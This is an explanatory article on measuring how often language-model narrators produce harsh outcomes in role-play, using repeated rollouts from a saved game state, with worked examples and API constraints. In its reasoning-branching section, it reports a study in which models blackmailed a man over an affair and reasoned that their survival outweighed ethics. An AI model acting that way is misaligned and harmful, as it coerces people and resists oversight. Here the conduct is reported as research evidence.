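# Repeated rollouts from a fixed role-play state: estimating how often harsh outcomes occur

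## What is measured when one role-play moment is continued many times

A language model that narrates a role-playing game can continue the same moment in many ways. The hero may die on the stairs in one continuation and find a rope in another. Experimenters use repeated rollouts to estimate how common each kind of ending is. They have the model continue one fixed moment many times and count the continuations that turn out badly for the character, whether through death, injury, capture, loss or failure. That count, divided by the total number of continuations, estimates the probability of a bad outcome from that moment. Much of the interest in this estimate comes from players, some of whom complain that language models write endings that are too kind.

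### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program generates text from these probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the lengthened text back into the model for the next draw. It stops when it draws an end marker or the text reaches a set length.

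*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a conditional probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. On this description, the same text always gives the same distribution, so two runs from the same text differ only because their random numbers differ.

Suppose a story has reached the words "The nearest guard", and the model gives "lunges" a probability of 0.5 and "raises" 0.3, with 0.2 left over for everything else, "hesitates" included. (These figures are invented.) A random number below 0.5 might then give "lunges", and one between 0.5 and 0.8 "raises". Whichever word comes up changes the probabilities for the word after it, since a guard who hesitates makes other sequels likely than a guard who lunges. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive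 Language Models with Potentials*, write the probability of a whole text *y* as the product of these steps:

*p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *p*(end | *y*)

A page of story takes several hundred draws, so any one page is extremely improbable. The useful quantity is the combined probability of all the pages on which the character dies.

### The narrator and the six guards

In the role-play considered here, the player writes what one character does and the model writes the rest. In a tabletop game, the game master does the model's job. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen et al., 2026) describes the game master as preparing the story, keeping it coherent and improvising around players, who are free to try anything the rules allow. AI Dungeon, a text game that Nick Walton released in 2019, gave this job to a language model. The player types an action or a line of narration, and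 the model continues the story.

The 50 Years of Text Games history of AI Dungeon, *2019*, stresses that the early game had no simulated world behind the words. Unlike a conventional computer game, it had no records of characters and possessions and no logic for combat. No rule decided whether a blow landed, so it landed if the words sampled from the model described a hit. Some later systems restore such a rule. In CriticaLLM, an automated game master that Berlaimont and colleagues built from language models, a twenty-sided die determines the result of each action in a fight.

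A transcript reprinted in 50 Years of Text Games shows how much an outcome can depend on which response the model happens to generate. The player, a wizard who has just opened a strange book, types that his mind is vibrating with an alien frequency. The model responds that he feels weak and tired. When the player requests a new response to the same line, the wizard instead feels stronger and more energetic than ever before.

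In an invented scene, a wounded, unarmed character charges six armed guards. The player has typed the charge, and the model must write what happens next. The outcome is harsh if the guards kill, maim or capture the character, but not if the character breaks through, the guards run, or their captain waves the character past. The branching point is the place in the transcript directly after the player's line, and each continuation sampled from there is a rollout.

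Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described such continuations as a tree that branches at every possible next token, with each finished story a single path through it. Shanahan and colleagues extended this picture with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a model to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates that last answer. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. They point out that a system can commit earlier if it writes itself a hidden note. Similarly, unless the text so far has established that the guards' captain is merciful, he becomes merciful or cruel when the model generates the words that show it.

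The share of bad endings therefore depends partly on how the rollouts fill in details the scene leaves open. Reynolds and McDonell distinguish the many futures that can follow from one situation from the many situations that one description can fit. In the guards scene, the six could be veterans or frightened recruits, and the gate behind them could be barred or ajar. Each rollout fills in these details in its own way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the guards turn out to be veterans in 70% of rollouts, and that the character comes to harm in 90% of those and in 20% of the rollouts with recruits. The overall share is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Adding the word "veteran" to the scene might raise it to 90% without changing how the model handles a fight against veterans.

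### The outcome rate

The rollouts estimate the outcome rate, which is the probability of a harsh outcome given the role-play state, the model, the decoding settings and the horizon. Changing any of these can change the rate.

The role-play state is everything that shapes the probabilities of the model's next turn, including the instructions, the transcript so far, any stored memory, the results of earlier dice rolls and the decoding settings. Decoding settings are the rules a program uses to draw tokens from the model's probabilities. One example is temperature, which sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. The definition lists these settings separately because an experimenter can run the same scene under several of them. The horizon is how far each rollout runs before someone scores it. If the horizon is one sentence, the character may still be running when the text stops.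 Ten turns later, the same character may have bled to death or slipped out of a cell. A low rate of harsh outcomes at a short horizon can therefore mean that the rollouts stopped before those outcomes occurred.

Re and colleagues supply the general form of the calculation. A test function *f* assigns a number to every finished text, and the quantity of interest is the average of *f* over everything the model could write, each text weighted by its probability. For the guards, let *f* equal 1 when the text contains the harsh outcome and 0 when it does not. The average is then the outcome rate:

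outcome rate = Σ *p*(*y* | state, model, settings, horizon) × *f*(*y*)

The sum runs over all possible continuations, which are too many to list. The standard solution is to draw independent continuations, score each one and average the scores. If a bad ending scores 1 and any other ending scores 0, the average is the share of rollouts that end badly. Re and colleagues note that this estimate has no systematic error and converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

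The same estimator also applies outside fiction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it for the event that a model reproduces a passage from a book almost word for word. The model is given the opening many times under a stated decoding scheme, and the estimate is the proportion of continuations that come close enough to the original. Fiction mostly makes *f* harder to apply, since people can disagree about whether a character who limps away has been maimed.

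A single transcript is one draw from this distribution, and its score is either 1 or 0. If the character dies in 69% of continuations, about three players in ten would see the character survive. A player who posted that result as proof that the model never lets anyone die would be reporting it accurately but drawing the wrong conclusion, because one survival rules out only a death rate of 100%.

### The complaint behind the number

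Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, trained its own narrator model, *Wayfarer-12B*. In the model card, the company reports hearing "over and over" from players that modern models are too nice and never let them fail or die. Latitude blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards a model for responses people prefer. That explanation may be right, but the card includes no measurements to support it.

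Latitude made Wayfarer as the remedy. *Wayfarer-12B* (2025), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, gives the model's publication date as 3 January 2025. Latitude started from Nemo, a base model (one trained only to predict text), and trained it further in two stages. The first stage used 180,000 examples of instructions and responses in chat form, and the second used an even mixture of synthetic text adventures and role-play.

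To make the adventures, the company had two language models play through scenarios published by AI Dungeon users. One model narrated and the other acted as the player. Neither had access to the other's underlying logic, so the player's moves could be unexpected. Five types of player played each scenario, with varied character starts, and each playthrough ran for about 8,000 tokens or until the main character died. The card describes the resulting tone as pessimistic, with frequent failure and no "plot armor", the convention that protects a hero because the story still needs them.

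This procedure is close to a rollout experiment, with a horizon of 8,000 tokens and a clear harsh outcome. The share of playthroughs that ended in a death would have been interesting, though it would be an average over many starting points, not the rate for any one of them. Latitude does not report that share in the card, or compare how often characters die under Wayfarer with how often they die under Nemo or the models that players had complained about. It does report that players liked Wayfarer even more than the company had expected.

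Player reactions are good evidence that people enjoyed the result and some evidence that it was harsher. They are weak evidence of how often harsh outcomes occur, because none of the conditions stays fixed in ordinary play. *AI Models and their Differences*, AI Dungeon's guide for players, describes modes that switch at random between several models without disclosing which, so a player's impression of such a mode can't be attributed to any one model. The guide suggests a temperature of 1.2 for the first Wayfarer, while the model card suggests 0.8. It also advises players who want less conflict to delete the phrase "dungeon master" from their instructions, which suggests that a couple of words in the role-play state can change how harsh the story gets.

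Players can also use the retry button to replace a death they dislike, so the transcripts that people keep and share have been filtered by those choices.

A questionnaire can also measure something other than the outcome rate. Berlaimont and colleagues surveyed nine experienced players of their automated game master, and six answered "no" or "rather no" when asked whether their choices had an impact. A narrator can ignore everything the player does and still kill the character, so these answers don't show how often harsh outcomes occur.

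GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* describes Latitude's second remedy, a later game in which a rules engine tracks health, possessions and long-term consequences so that the language model cannot override them. A developer choosing between a retrained narrator and a rules engine would want to know how often characters come to harm under each from the same starting scenes, which players' enthusiasm does not show.

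### How often, how often it should be, and why

People who complain about soft narrators tend to conflate how often the guards win, how often they ought to win, and why the two figures differ, if they do. Repeated rollouts measure only how often the guards win under the stated conditions.

How often the guards ought to win depends on a standard from outside the model. Someone thinking of real violence would expect six armed guards to stop a wounded, unarmed attacker nearly every time. A writer of swashbuckling serials could reasonably want the character through the gate by the end of the chapter. Latitude set its target by what makes a good game. That target evidently does not suit every player, since AI Dungeon gives tips for toning Wayfarer down. A 30% win rate for the guards could therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Softening means that harsh outcomes occur less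 often, or in milder form, than a stated standard implies.

If the rate falls below an agreed standard, there are several possible causes. Latitude attributes the shortfall to later training, and Shanahan and colleagues allow that guardrails added this way can dampen a model's creativity. They also describe the model as drawing on archetypes and narrative structures in its training text, which suggests a different cause. Heroes in novels probably survive reckless charges far more often than real people do, and a model that has learned from novels could reproduce that pattern without any later training. The instructions or the decoding settings might also be responsible. In the guards scene, each of these causes could produce the same 30%, so distinguishing them requires measuring at least one more rate, from the same scene with a single condition changed.

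## Freezing the role-play state and running it forward

To measure the outcome rate of the guards scene, an experimenter saves the role-play state, has the model continue from there to the horizon, and restores the saved copy for the next rollout. All rollouts should start from the same state and differ only in their random draws and what follows from them.

### What to save

A role-play program usually sends the model a good deal of text that the player never sees, so a copy of the visible transcript is not enough. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, offer a notation for the full state. Their tutorial concerns agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools and act on the results. A game master with dice and a character sheet fits that description. At round *r* the state is

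*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, *Tools*ᵣ, *E*ᵣ)

Here *G* is the user's goal, *C* the conversation so far, *M* memory and retrieved material, *Tools* the available tools, and *E* the environment, such as files, databases and the clock. In the guards scene, *C* ends with the charge that the player typed. *M* might hold a note from an earlier session that the captain owes the character a favour. The dice roller belongs to *Tools* and the character sheet to *E*. Before each call the program turns all this into a single sequence of text, the model context, and the model works only from that. The reply *Y* is then a random draw:

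*Y*ᵣ ~ *D*_λ(*P*_θ(· | *S*ᵣ))

*P*_θ stands for the token probabilities of a model with weights θ, and *D*_λ for a decoding procedure with settings λ. Hydari and Iqbal add that the reply is no longer random if the experimenter also fixes the state of the pseudo-random number generator and the numerical environment. Repeated rollouts require varying the generator's state while keeping everything else fixed. If the experimenter fixes the seed too, every rollout will produce the same continuation, and the estimated rate of harsh outcomes will be exactly 0% or 100%.

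For a typical role-play, the save should contain the following.

| Component | What goes wrong if it changes between rollouts |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | A line about being merciless or forgiving can shift the rate by itself. Some programs also rewrite the prompt on every request, for instance to insert the time. |
| Exact transcript | Trimming or summarising old turns can remove the sentence that left the character unarmed. |
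| Character sheet | If one rollout deducts health and saves the result, the next rollout starts with a weaker character. |
| Retrieved memory | A new search can return different notes, so the captain owes a favour in some rollouts only. |
| Hidden reasoning from earlier turns | The model may have settled there that the guards are veterans. Without that text, each rollout settles the point again. |
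| Dice already rolled | A new roll replaces luck that the scene has already had. |
| Model identifier | The rollouts come from two models, and the pooled rate describes neither. |
| Settings | A different temperature or amount of reasoning changes the probabilities, and a lower length limit cuts some stories off early. |

Saving the assembled model context covers several of these rows for the first reply. Each rollout of several turns also needs its own copy of the program's records, because the program will assemble new contexts from them as the story goes on.

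Dice rolls need to be recorded, and the experimenter also has to decide whether a roll is fixed in the saved state or made anew in each rollout. In an invented example, a character needs 16 or more on a twenty-sided die to break through, and the guards win in 90% of continuations after a failed roll and 10% after a successful one. If the die showed 4 before the branching point, the guards win in 90% of rollouts. If each rollout makes its own roll, they win in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Either figure can be correct, depending on whether the saved state comes after the roll or before it.

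Default settings are easy to overlook. Anthropic's Claude models have an effort setting that governs how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits this setting runs at medium effort on Opus 5.5, whereas on Opus 5 it ran at high. An experimenter who swapped one model for the other without specifying effort would therefore change both the model and the effort level.

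Some variation remains even with a perfect save. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a hosted service may batch a request with different requests each time, which can slightly alter the token probabilities. Setting a seed doesn't remove this effect, because it occurs before sampling.

### Checking that the restored state is the same state

A saved state can be incomplete without anyone noticing. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in robotics, where the state includes both the simulated world and the program controlling the robot. They ran 1,562 simulated episodes, saved the complete state every eight or ten steps, and restored many of these checkpoints, each in a fresh process, to run 128,340 branches. Before interpreting any branch, they applied a replay test in which a restored run, with the random perturbations switched off, had to reproduce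 the original run's continuation.

An experimenter who runs a language model locally can test a saved state by fixing the seed, letting the scene play on for several turns, restoring the save, playing it again, and comparing the two texts token by token. A mismatch means that the save lacks something or that the numerical environment has changed. A match is weaker evidence that the save is complete, because it covers only one path through the story. For example, if the save omits an inventory file that the program opens only when the character uses an item, a replay in which the character uses nothing will still match.

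Hosted models rarely allow such an exact test. In its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that even a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. The experimenter can still check the requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation recommends capturing the exact requests a program sends and checking that their instructions, tools and shared messages match byte for byte. The same check would catch a rewritten system prompt or a trimmed transcript in a role-play experiment.

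### Choosing the branching point

The branching point determines which choices are fixed and which ones each rollout makes anew. If rollouts branch before the player's line, the character may charge in some and surrender in others, so the rate of harsh outcomes depends on how often the character charges as well as how often the guards succeed. Branching directly after the line fixes the charge, so the rate reflects only the narrator's response to it.

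A branching point inside the narrator's reply also fixes some of the narrator's words, and even a few words can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose that after "The nearest guard" the character comes to harm in 84% of stories that continue with "lunges", 60% of those with "raises" and 45% of the rest. With the probabilities given earlier for these words, the rate from before that point is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 69%. Branching just after "lunges" would give 84%. Branching after the guard's spear had gone through the character's chest would give nearly 100%, which is poor evidence of how the model handles characters who charge at guards.

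Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, carried out this kind of calculation along whole responses. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write a response, which they called the base path, and recorded the most probable alternative tokens at each position. For every position and every sufficiently probable alternative, they kept the text up to that point, inserted the alternative, and sampled a batch of completions. A different language model extracted the final answer from each completion. The distribution of outcomes at position *t* is then

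*o*ₜ = Σ *p*(*w* | text before *t*) × *o*ₜ,*w*

where the sum runs over the possible tokens *w*, and *o*ₜ,*w* is the distribution of final answers when *w* comes at position *t*. Plotted along the response, *o*ₜ shows where the answer became likely. Bigelow and colleagues fitted statistical models to these curves and accepted that a response contained an abrupt change only when the odds in favour of one exceeded nine to one.

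They found such changes in many responses across seven tasks. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the distribution of answers suddenly concentrated on a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some pivotal tokens were unsurprising. For example, a model asked for the British head of state gives a different answer after writing that the year is 2021 than after writing that it is 2024. Others were less expected, such as punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

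GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may have fewer of these pivots. Bigelow and colleagues also mention a story in which Billy wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship, but they offer it as an illustration, not a measurement. Their observation that the earlier text largely determines the last few tokens of a response applies to any model that writes token by token. A branch near the end of the narrator's reply will therefore show little variation, however many rollouts the experimenter runs.

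The experimenter can find out when a particular death became likely by moving the branching point backwards through the reply and seeing where the rate falls. This takes a lot of compute, since 100 rollouts from each position in a 300-token reply add up to 30,000 continuations, not counting any for alternative tokens.

### Branching inside the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning may already settle the outcome. A model might reason that the charge is hopeless and ought to end in capture, and then narrate a capture. The reasoning for the reply under study is part of the rollout, so the model writes it anew each time. To find out how that reasoning affects the outcome, an experimenter has to branch partway through it.

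In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran repeated rollouts of a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. From each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that had led to blackmail. At each sentence in a chain, they kept the reasoning up to that point and generated 100 new continuations. A language model sorted the results into six classes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

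Macar and colleagues argue against studying a single sample because a reasoning model can produce many different chains from one prompt, and one chain can't show which of its sentences affected the result. Some chains contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and anyone reading one of these chains alone would probably take self-preservation to be the motive. When such a sentence was deleted, the model often expressed the same idea later in the chain, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer appeared. This took between one and four attempts for sentences about self-preservation. Removing the idea hardly changed the distribution of outcomes, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

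The same caution applies to a narrator. If the reasoning in one transcript includes the idea of going easy on a new player and the character then survives, that idea may have had little effect on the outcome. Comparing survival rates in rollouts with and without the idea would test this much better.

*Thought Branches* also gives a reason to branch from sentences the model generated rather than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences intended to discourage blackmail, some handwritten and some that the model had generated itself at the same place. The handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own changed it much more and in some cases eliminated it. 24.5% of the handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. To find out what follows when a guard hesitates, it is therefore better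 to sample until a guard hesitates and branch there than to type the hesitation in. The gap may be smaller in fiction, because a story can accommodate an odd sentence more easily than an argument about what to do can.

Reasoning can also preserve the influence of an instruction after the experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked chains of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then attached the opening sentences of each chain to the same question without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. By analogy, a model might stay somewhat lenient if the experimenter deletes "go easy on the player" from the system prompt but keeps the reasoning from earlier turns.

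### Who plays the character after the branch

When a rollout runs beyond one reply, someone or something has to choose the player's later moves. The simplest design has no later player turns. The model writes one reply, or one long passage in which it narrates the player's character as well as the guards. In a long passage, the rate of harsh outcomes depends partly on what the model makes the character do. It may have the character throw down a weapon and beg when most players would have kept running.

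A fixed script gives every rollout the same later player lines, such as "I make for the gate" followed by "I drag the bar aside". This keeps the player constant when an experimenter compares two models or two wordings of the scene. But a script cannot respond to events. If the guards have already chained the character to a wall, the line about the gate makes no sense. The narrator may refuse it, or may ignore the chains so that the character can move, in which case the script has lowered the rate of harsh outcomes.

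A simulated player avoids that problem. A second language model reads each reply and writes the next move, much as in the playthroughs Latitude generated to train Wayfarer. The rate then depends on the second model too, since a player instructed to be cautious may back away on turn 2 and live, while a reckless one attacks the captain. The save has to include this model's identifier, instructions and settings, and its random draws should vary along with the narrator's.

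Each arrangement defines a different outcome rate, and the differences can be large. In one group of 66 failed robot runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for saved checkpoints from which success was still at least as likely as failure. They found such a checkpoint in 14 runs when the robot's controller carried on as before, and in 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery manoeuvre from the same saved states. In other groups, the manoeuvre reduced the chance of success.

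In a role-play, a result such as "the guards win 69% of the time" is incomplete without a description of the player. A simulated player is probably the best choice for studying what people experience in a game, provided it behaves roughly like those people. A single reply with no later player turns gives a cleaner comparison of two narrators, but it limits how far the story can go.

### How far to run

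In a hypothetical rollout, the character knocks down one guard on turn 1, takes a cut to the thigh, and gets through the gate by the end of turn 2. The character hides in a mill on turn 3 and bleeds through turns 4 and 5 while the guards search with dogs. On turn 6, the guards drag the character out in chains. This rollout counts as an escape if the horizon is two turns, but as a capture if it is six.

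The outcome rate at a horizon of *h* turns is the probability that the first harsh event occurs by turn *h*. This rate cannot fall as *h* grows, provided that a harsh event still counts when the character later recovers. Suppose that 30 of 100 rollouts contain a harsh event by turn 2, and 69 by turn 6. An experiment that stops at turn 2 would miss 39 of those 69 rollouts.

A short horizon can also distort a comparison between narrators. Two narrators might both harm the character in 69% of rollouts by turn 6, but one usually does so in the first clash and the other after a long chase. At turn 2, the second would look far less harsh, although it only takes longer to reach the harm. Reporting the rate at several horizons helps with this difference in pacing. Counting words instead of turns helps only when one model writes much longer replies than another.

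Limits on output length can accidentally cut a rollout short. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on a response, and a model can reach the limit before it produces any visible text. An experimenter who scores the blank response as "no harm" will underestimate how often the narrator produces harsh outcomes.

An experiment that branches one story at several points needs a rule for how long each branch runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave each branch only what was left of the original 220 steps, so a branch from step 48 had 172 steps. The equivalent in a role-play is to stop every rollout at the same turn of the scene. Restarting the count at each branch would give later branches extra story in which something could go wrong.

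### Fifty next chapters

Fong, Gui and Yang (2026), in *Modeling Story Expectations*, used repeated continuations to estimate what readers expect to happen next in a story. They were studying why people keep reading, but the design works equally well for estimating outcome rates. The state consists of the chapters so far and a very short prompt. The system prompt describes the model as an average reader, and the user message is a request to continue the story with the next chapter. Rollouts branch at the chapter break and run for one chapter, with no further turns supplied.

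They generated 50 continuations for each chapter because, in a sensitivity analysis, the distributions of the features they studied stabilized at around that number. They left the temperature at its default of 1 because they found that high values produced incoherent text. From each imagined chapter they extracted numerical features, such as how positive or emotionally arousing the text was, and averaged each feature over the 50 continuations. Scoring harm to the main character in the same way would estimate the outcome rate at a horizon of one chapter.

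Fong and colleagues tested their averages against what survey respondents said they expected from the next chapter and, for stories on an online reading platform, against the chapters the writers actually wrote. The averages correlated with both on every feature studied.

That is encouraging, but a correlation is a weak test of whether the imagined chapters are as harsh as the real ones. If every imagined chapter were somewhat gentler than the real one, the grimmest stories could still have the grimmest imagined chapters. The correlation would remain, but the estimated rate of harm would be too low in every story.

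The prompt also limits how far the results apply to role-play. A model told to be an average reader might kill the protagonist more or less often than the same model told to run a game. Fifty continuations were enough for features like emotional tone, but they may be too few for an event as rare as the protagonist's death.

### Branching points that commercial models rule out

Branching in the middle of a reply requires a model that will continue a partly written answer. Anthropic calls this prefill. If the last message in a request is the assistant's, the model continues from where that message ends. Anthropic used to recommend prefill in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for several uses, including keeping a character consistent in role-play.

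Many of Anthropic's current models no longer accept requests that end with a partial reply. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* states that Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error for these requests, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models allow them. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models also return an error. Rollouts on the models that return errors can't branch mid-sentence, but they can still branch directly after the player's line.

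As a substitute for prefill, Anthropic suggests quoting the unfinished text in the user's message and asking the model to continue from where the text stops. This changes the state being tested, because the model now receives the half-finished sentence as a quotation inside a request and may well restart the sentence or take it somewhere else. The resulting rate could differ from the rate at the original branching point, and the difference can't be measured directly on a model that doesn't accept prefill.

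Branching inside the reasoning is impossible on a wider range of models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model. Developers receive either a summary written by another model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full text. They cannot turn the reasoning off on Opus 5.5 or on any of the Fable and Mythos models that Anthropic lists. According to OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-5.5, developers can likewise get summaries and encrypted copies but not the raw text. The sentence-by-sentence resampling that Macar and colleagues used is therefore impossible on these models, but it can be done on models that an experimenter can download and run. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose raw reasoning is available according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

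A frozen state can include encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, which a developer can send back unread, but on some models Anthropic now checks that nothing before that reasoning has changed. According to the help-centre version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder for others to extract the reasoning and train rival models on it.

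Plain repetition passes the check because each rollout only adds text at the end. Changing "recruits" to "veterans" in an earlier message fails the check, and the request fails with it unless the developer chooses to have the affected reasoning dropped. If the edited scene loses its reasoning and the original keeps it, the two conditions differ in more than the guards' experience. Removing the earlier reasoning from both makes the comparison fair, but neither condition then matches what a player would have met in the game.

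Comparisons between models have the same problem. When a conversation moves from Opus 5.5 to most other Claude models, the service discards the earlier reasoning, so the second model continues from a less complete state than the first. Other laboratories may also be unable to reproduce a frozen state. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If another laboratory replays a published state from its own account, the service drops the reasoning and continues without returning an error.

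## Deciding which continuations count as harsh

A judge, either a person or a language model, reads each of the hundred or so stories the rollouts produced and assigns it to one of the outcome classes in a written rubric. The outcome distribution is the share of rollouts in each class, and the outcome rate is the total share in the harsh classes.

### A rubric for the guards scene

This rubric orders the possible results of the charge from harshest to mildest. The counts are invented.

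| Class | What happens by the horizon | Rollouts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | The character dies. | 22 |
| Lasting injury or capture | The character takes a new wound that would need weeks to heal, or the guards take the character prisoner. | 47 |
| Minor setback | The character gets a graze, loses something replaceable or has to retreat from the gate. | 14 |
| Escape by luck or rescue | The character avoids harm only through chance or someone else's help. | 11 |
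| No consequence | The character gets through, or the guards give way, at no cost. | 6 |

If the top two classes count as harsh, the rate is 69%. An experimenter studying the complaint that characters never fail might also count minor setbacks, which would give 83% for the same stories. It is best to choose the cutoff before reading any rollouts, and to report the whole distribution so that readers can apply a different one.

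The character is already wounded when the scene starts, so only new injuries count. Each rollout goes in the harshest class it reaches at any point, so a character who is captured and then freed by friends still counts as captured. Luck and rescue have their own class because they are common forms of plot armor. Two narrators might both spare the character in 31% of rollouts, but players who complain about soft narrators would probably object more to one that sends in a passing knight than to one that has the character talk past the captain.

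The judge also has to separate what happens from how grimly the narrator tells it. In one invented rollout, the torches gutter and a grim captain steps aside to let the character through the gate, so the correct class is "no consequence" despite the dark tone. In another, the narrator jokes about the guards' six spears against the hero's none, but the hero dies. An emotion classifier like the one in the Narrative Flattening study could easily rank the first as harsher, and the escalation scores used in war-game experiments measure something different from both tone and outcome. A rubric can guard against this confusion by having the judge write one plain sentence about what happened to the character before choosing a class. If tone is also of interest, it can have a separate score.

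### Rollouts that fit no class

Some rollouts have no clear outcome. Suppose that in another invented set of 100, 80 end clearly, 54 of them harshly, and the other 20 fit no class. Dropping all 20 gives a rate of 54/80, or 67.5%. The table shows how the rate changes if the experimenter adds a group of them back.

| Group added to the 80 clear rollouts | Rate if the group counts as not harsh | Rate if the group counts as harsh |
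|---|---|---|
| 8 refusals | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| 2 breaks of character | 65.9% | 68.3% |
| 6 blocked or rewritten actions | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| 4 unfinished stories | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| All 20 | 54.0% | 74.0% |

Dropping refusals makes sense for measuring how stories end when the model agrees to tell them, but it can mislead someone choosing a narrator for a game. Suppose one narrator never refuses and harms the character in 60 of 100 rollouts, while another refuses 30 times and harms the character in 42 of the remaining 70. Both have a rate of 60% once refusals are dropped, but players with the second narrator see a harsh ending only 42% of the time. A model probably also refuses more often when the scene is turning violent, so dropping refusals may remove the rollouts that would have ended worst. Any report should therefore give the refusal rate alongside the outcome rate.

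A narrator may step out of the story to ask whether the player is happy for the character to die. If the story then resumes, the judge can ignore the interruption and score what follows. If the rollout ends on the question, it has no outcome and is best handled like a refusal. If the player is simulated, its answer may decide whether the character lives, so its instructions should specify how to respond.

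*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a narrator blocking and rewriting a player's actions. The paper's benchmark has 100 interactive stories based on film synopses. One language model narrates, another acts as a deliberately difficult player, and an automated auditor ends the run at the first confirmed contradiction. In the story based on *Predator*, the player starts a ship's self-destruct sequence with a 60-second timer and then activates the escape pod. The narrator replies that the sequence "halts, awaiting final confirmation" and that the pod remains dormant. It gives no cause for either failure and instead introduces a new energy signal.

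The player had set up a scene in which the character would probably either escape in the pod or die in the explosion, and the narrator wrote neither ending. A judge forced to choose from the five classes might well pick "no consequence". The rate of harsh outcomes would then fall, even though the character had not survived any danger.

Ma and colleagues allow a narrator to block an action if it acknowledges the attempt and explains the result. The same rule works for the guards. If a portcullis drops in front of the charging character, the narrator has dealt with the charge, and the judge scores what happens next. If the character just never reaches the guards, the rollout should go in a separate class for unresolved actions. The boundaries between classes can still be hard to apply. In the paper's appendix, the *Predator* case is classified as inadequate resolution, while the main text presents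 what seems to be the same episode as an ignored action.

A narrator can also change what the player did. In the benchmark's *From Russia with Love* story, the player sends a message about entering a hangar, but the narrator has the character delete it unsent. If the player charges the guards, the equivalent would be "you think better of it and lower your fists". Cancelling the charge keeps the character safe, so a narrator that often does this may be softening the story in a way that the five classes would not capture.

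Conflicts over the player's input ended between 11% and 31% of runs, depending on the narrator model. These runs could last up to 100 turns, so the rate would probably be lower in a short scene. Ma and colleagues also told the narrators to prioritize advancing the plot over carrying out the player's actions, which must have encouraged them to block some of those actions.

If the guards are still searching for an unharmed character when a rollout reaches its six-turn horizon, the rollout counts as not harsh at that horizon, though the number of rollouts that end this way is still worth reporting. If a length limit cuts the text off on turn three, the result at turn six is unknown. The experimenter can continue that story from where it stopped or rerun the whole set with a higher limit. Replacing only the cut-off stories with fresh rollouts would favour stories that end quickly.

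The judge should not guess how an unfinished story would have ended. Ma and colleagues told their auditor not to record a process as a completed outcome, or a character's statement as a fact. Under those rules, a spear on its way to the character's chest does not yet count as a death, and neither does a guard's shout that the intruder is dead.

### From event types to entropy

In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) built distributions from repeated continuations to study how people organise their thoughts. They had 1,100 people type the story of Cinderella and a description of a typical daily routine, then divided each account into units of roughly one idea. At each unit, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, everything the person had written so far and sampled 50 versions of the next unit, using a temperature of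 1.2 to encourage variety.

A classifier then assigned each continuation to its most likely event. Cinderella had eight possible events, such as the loss of the slipper, and the daily routine had eleven. To train the classifier, Nour and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the units people had written, allowing it to answer that no event fitted. It labelled each unit three times, and they kept the most common answer. The classifier matched these labels more than 80% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. This agreement is good evidence that the classifier learned GPT-4o-mini's labels, but not that people would have chosen the same ones.

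The 50 events gave a distribution for each point in the account, and Nour and colleagues took its entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

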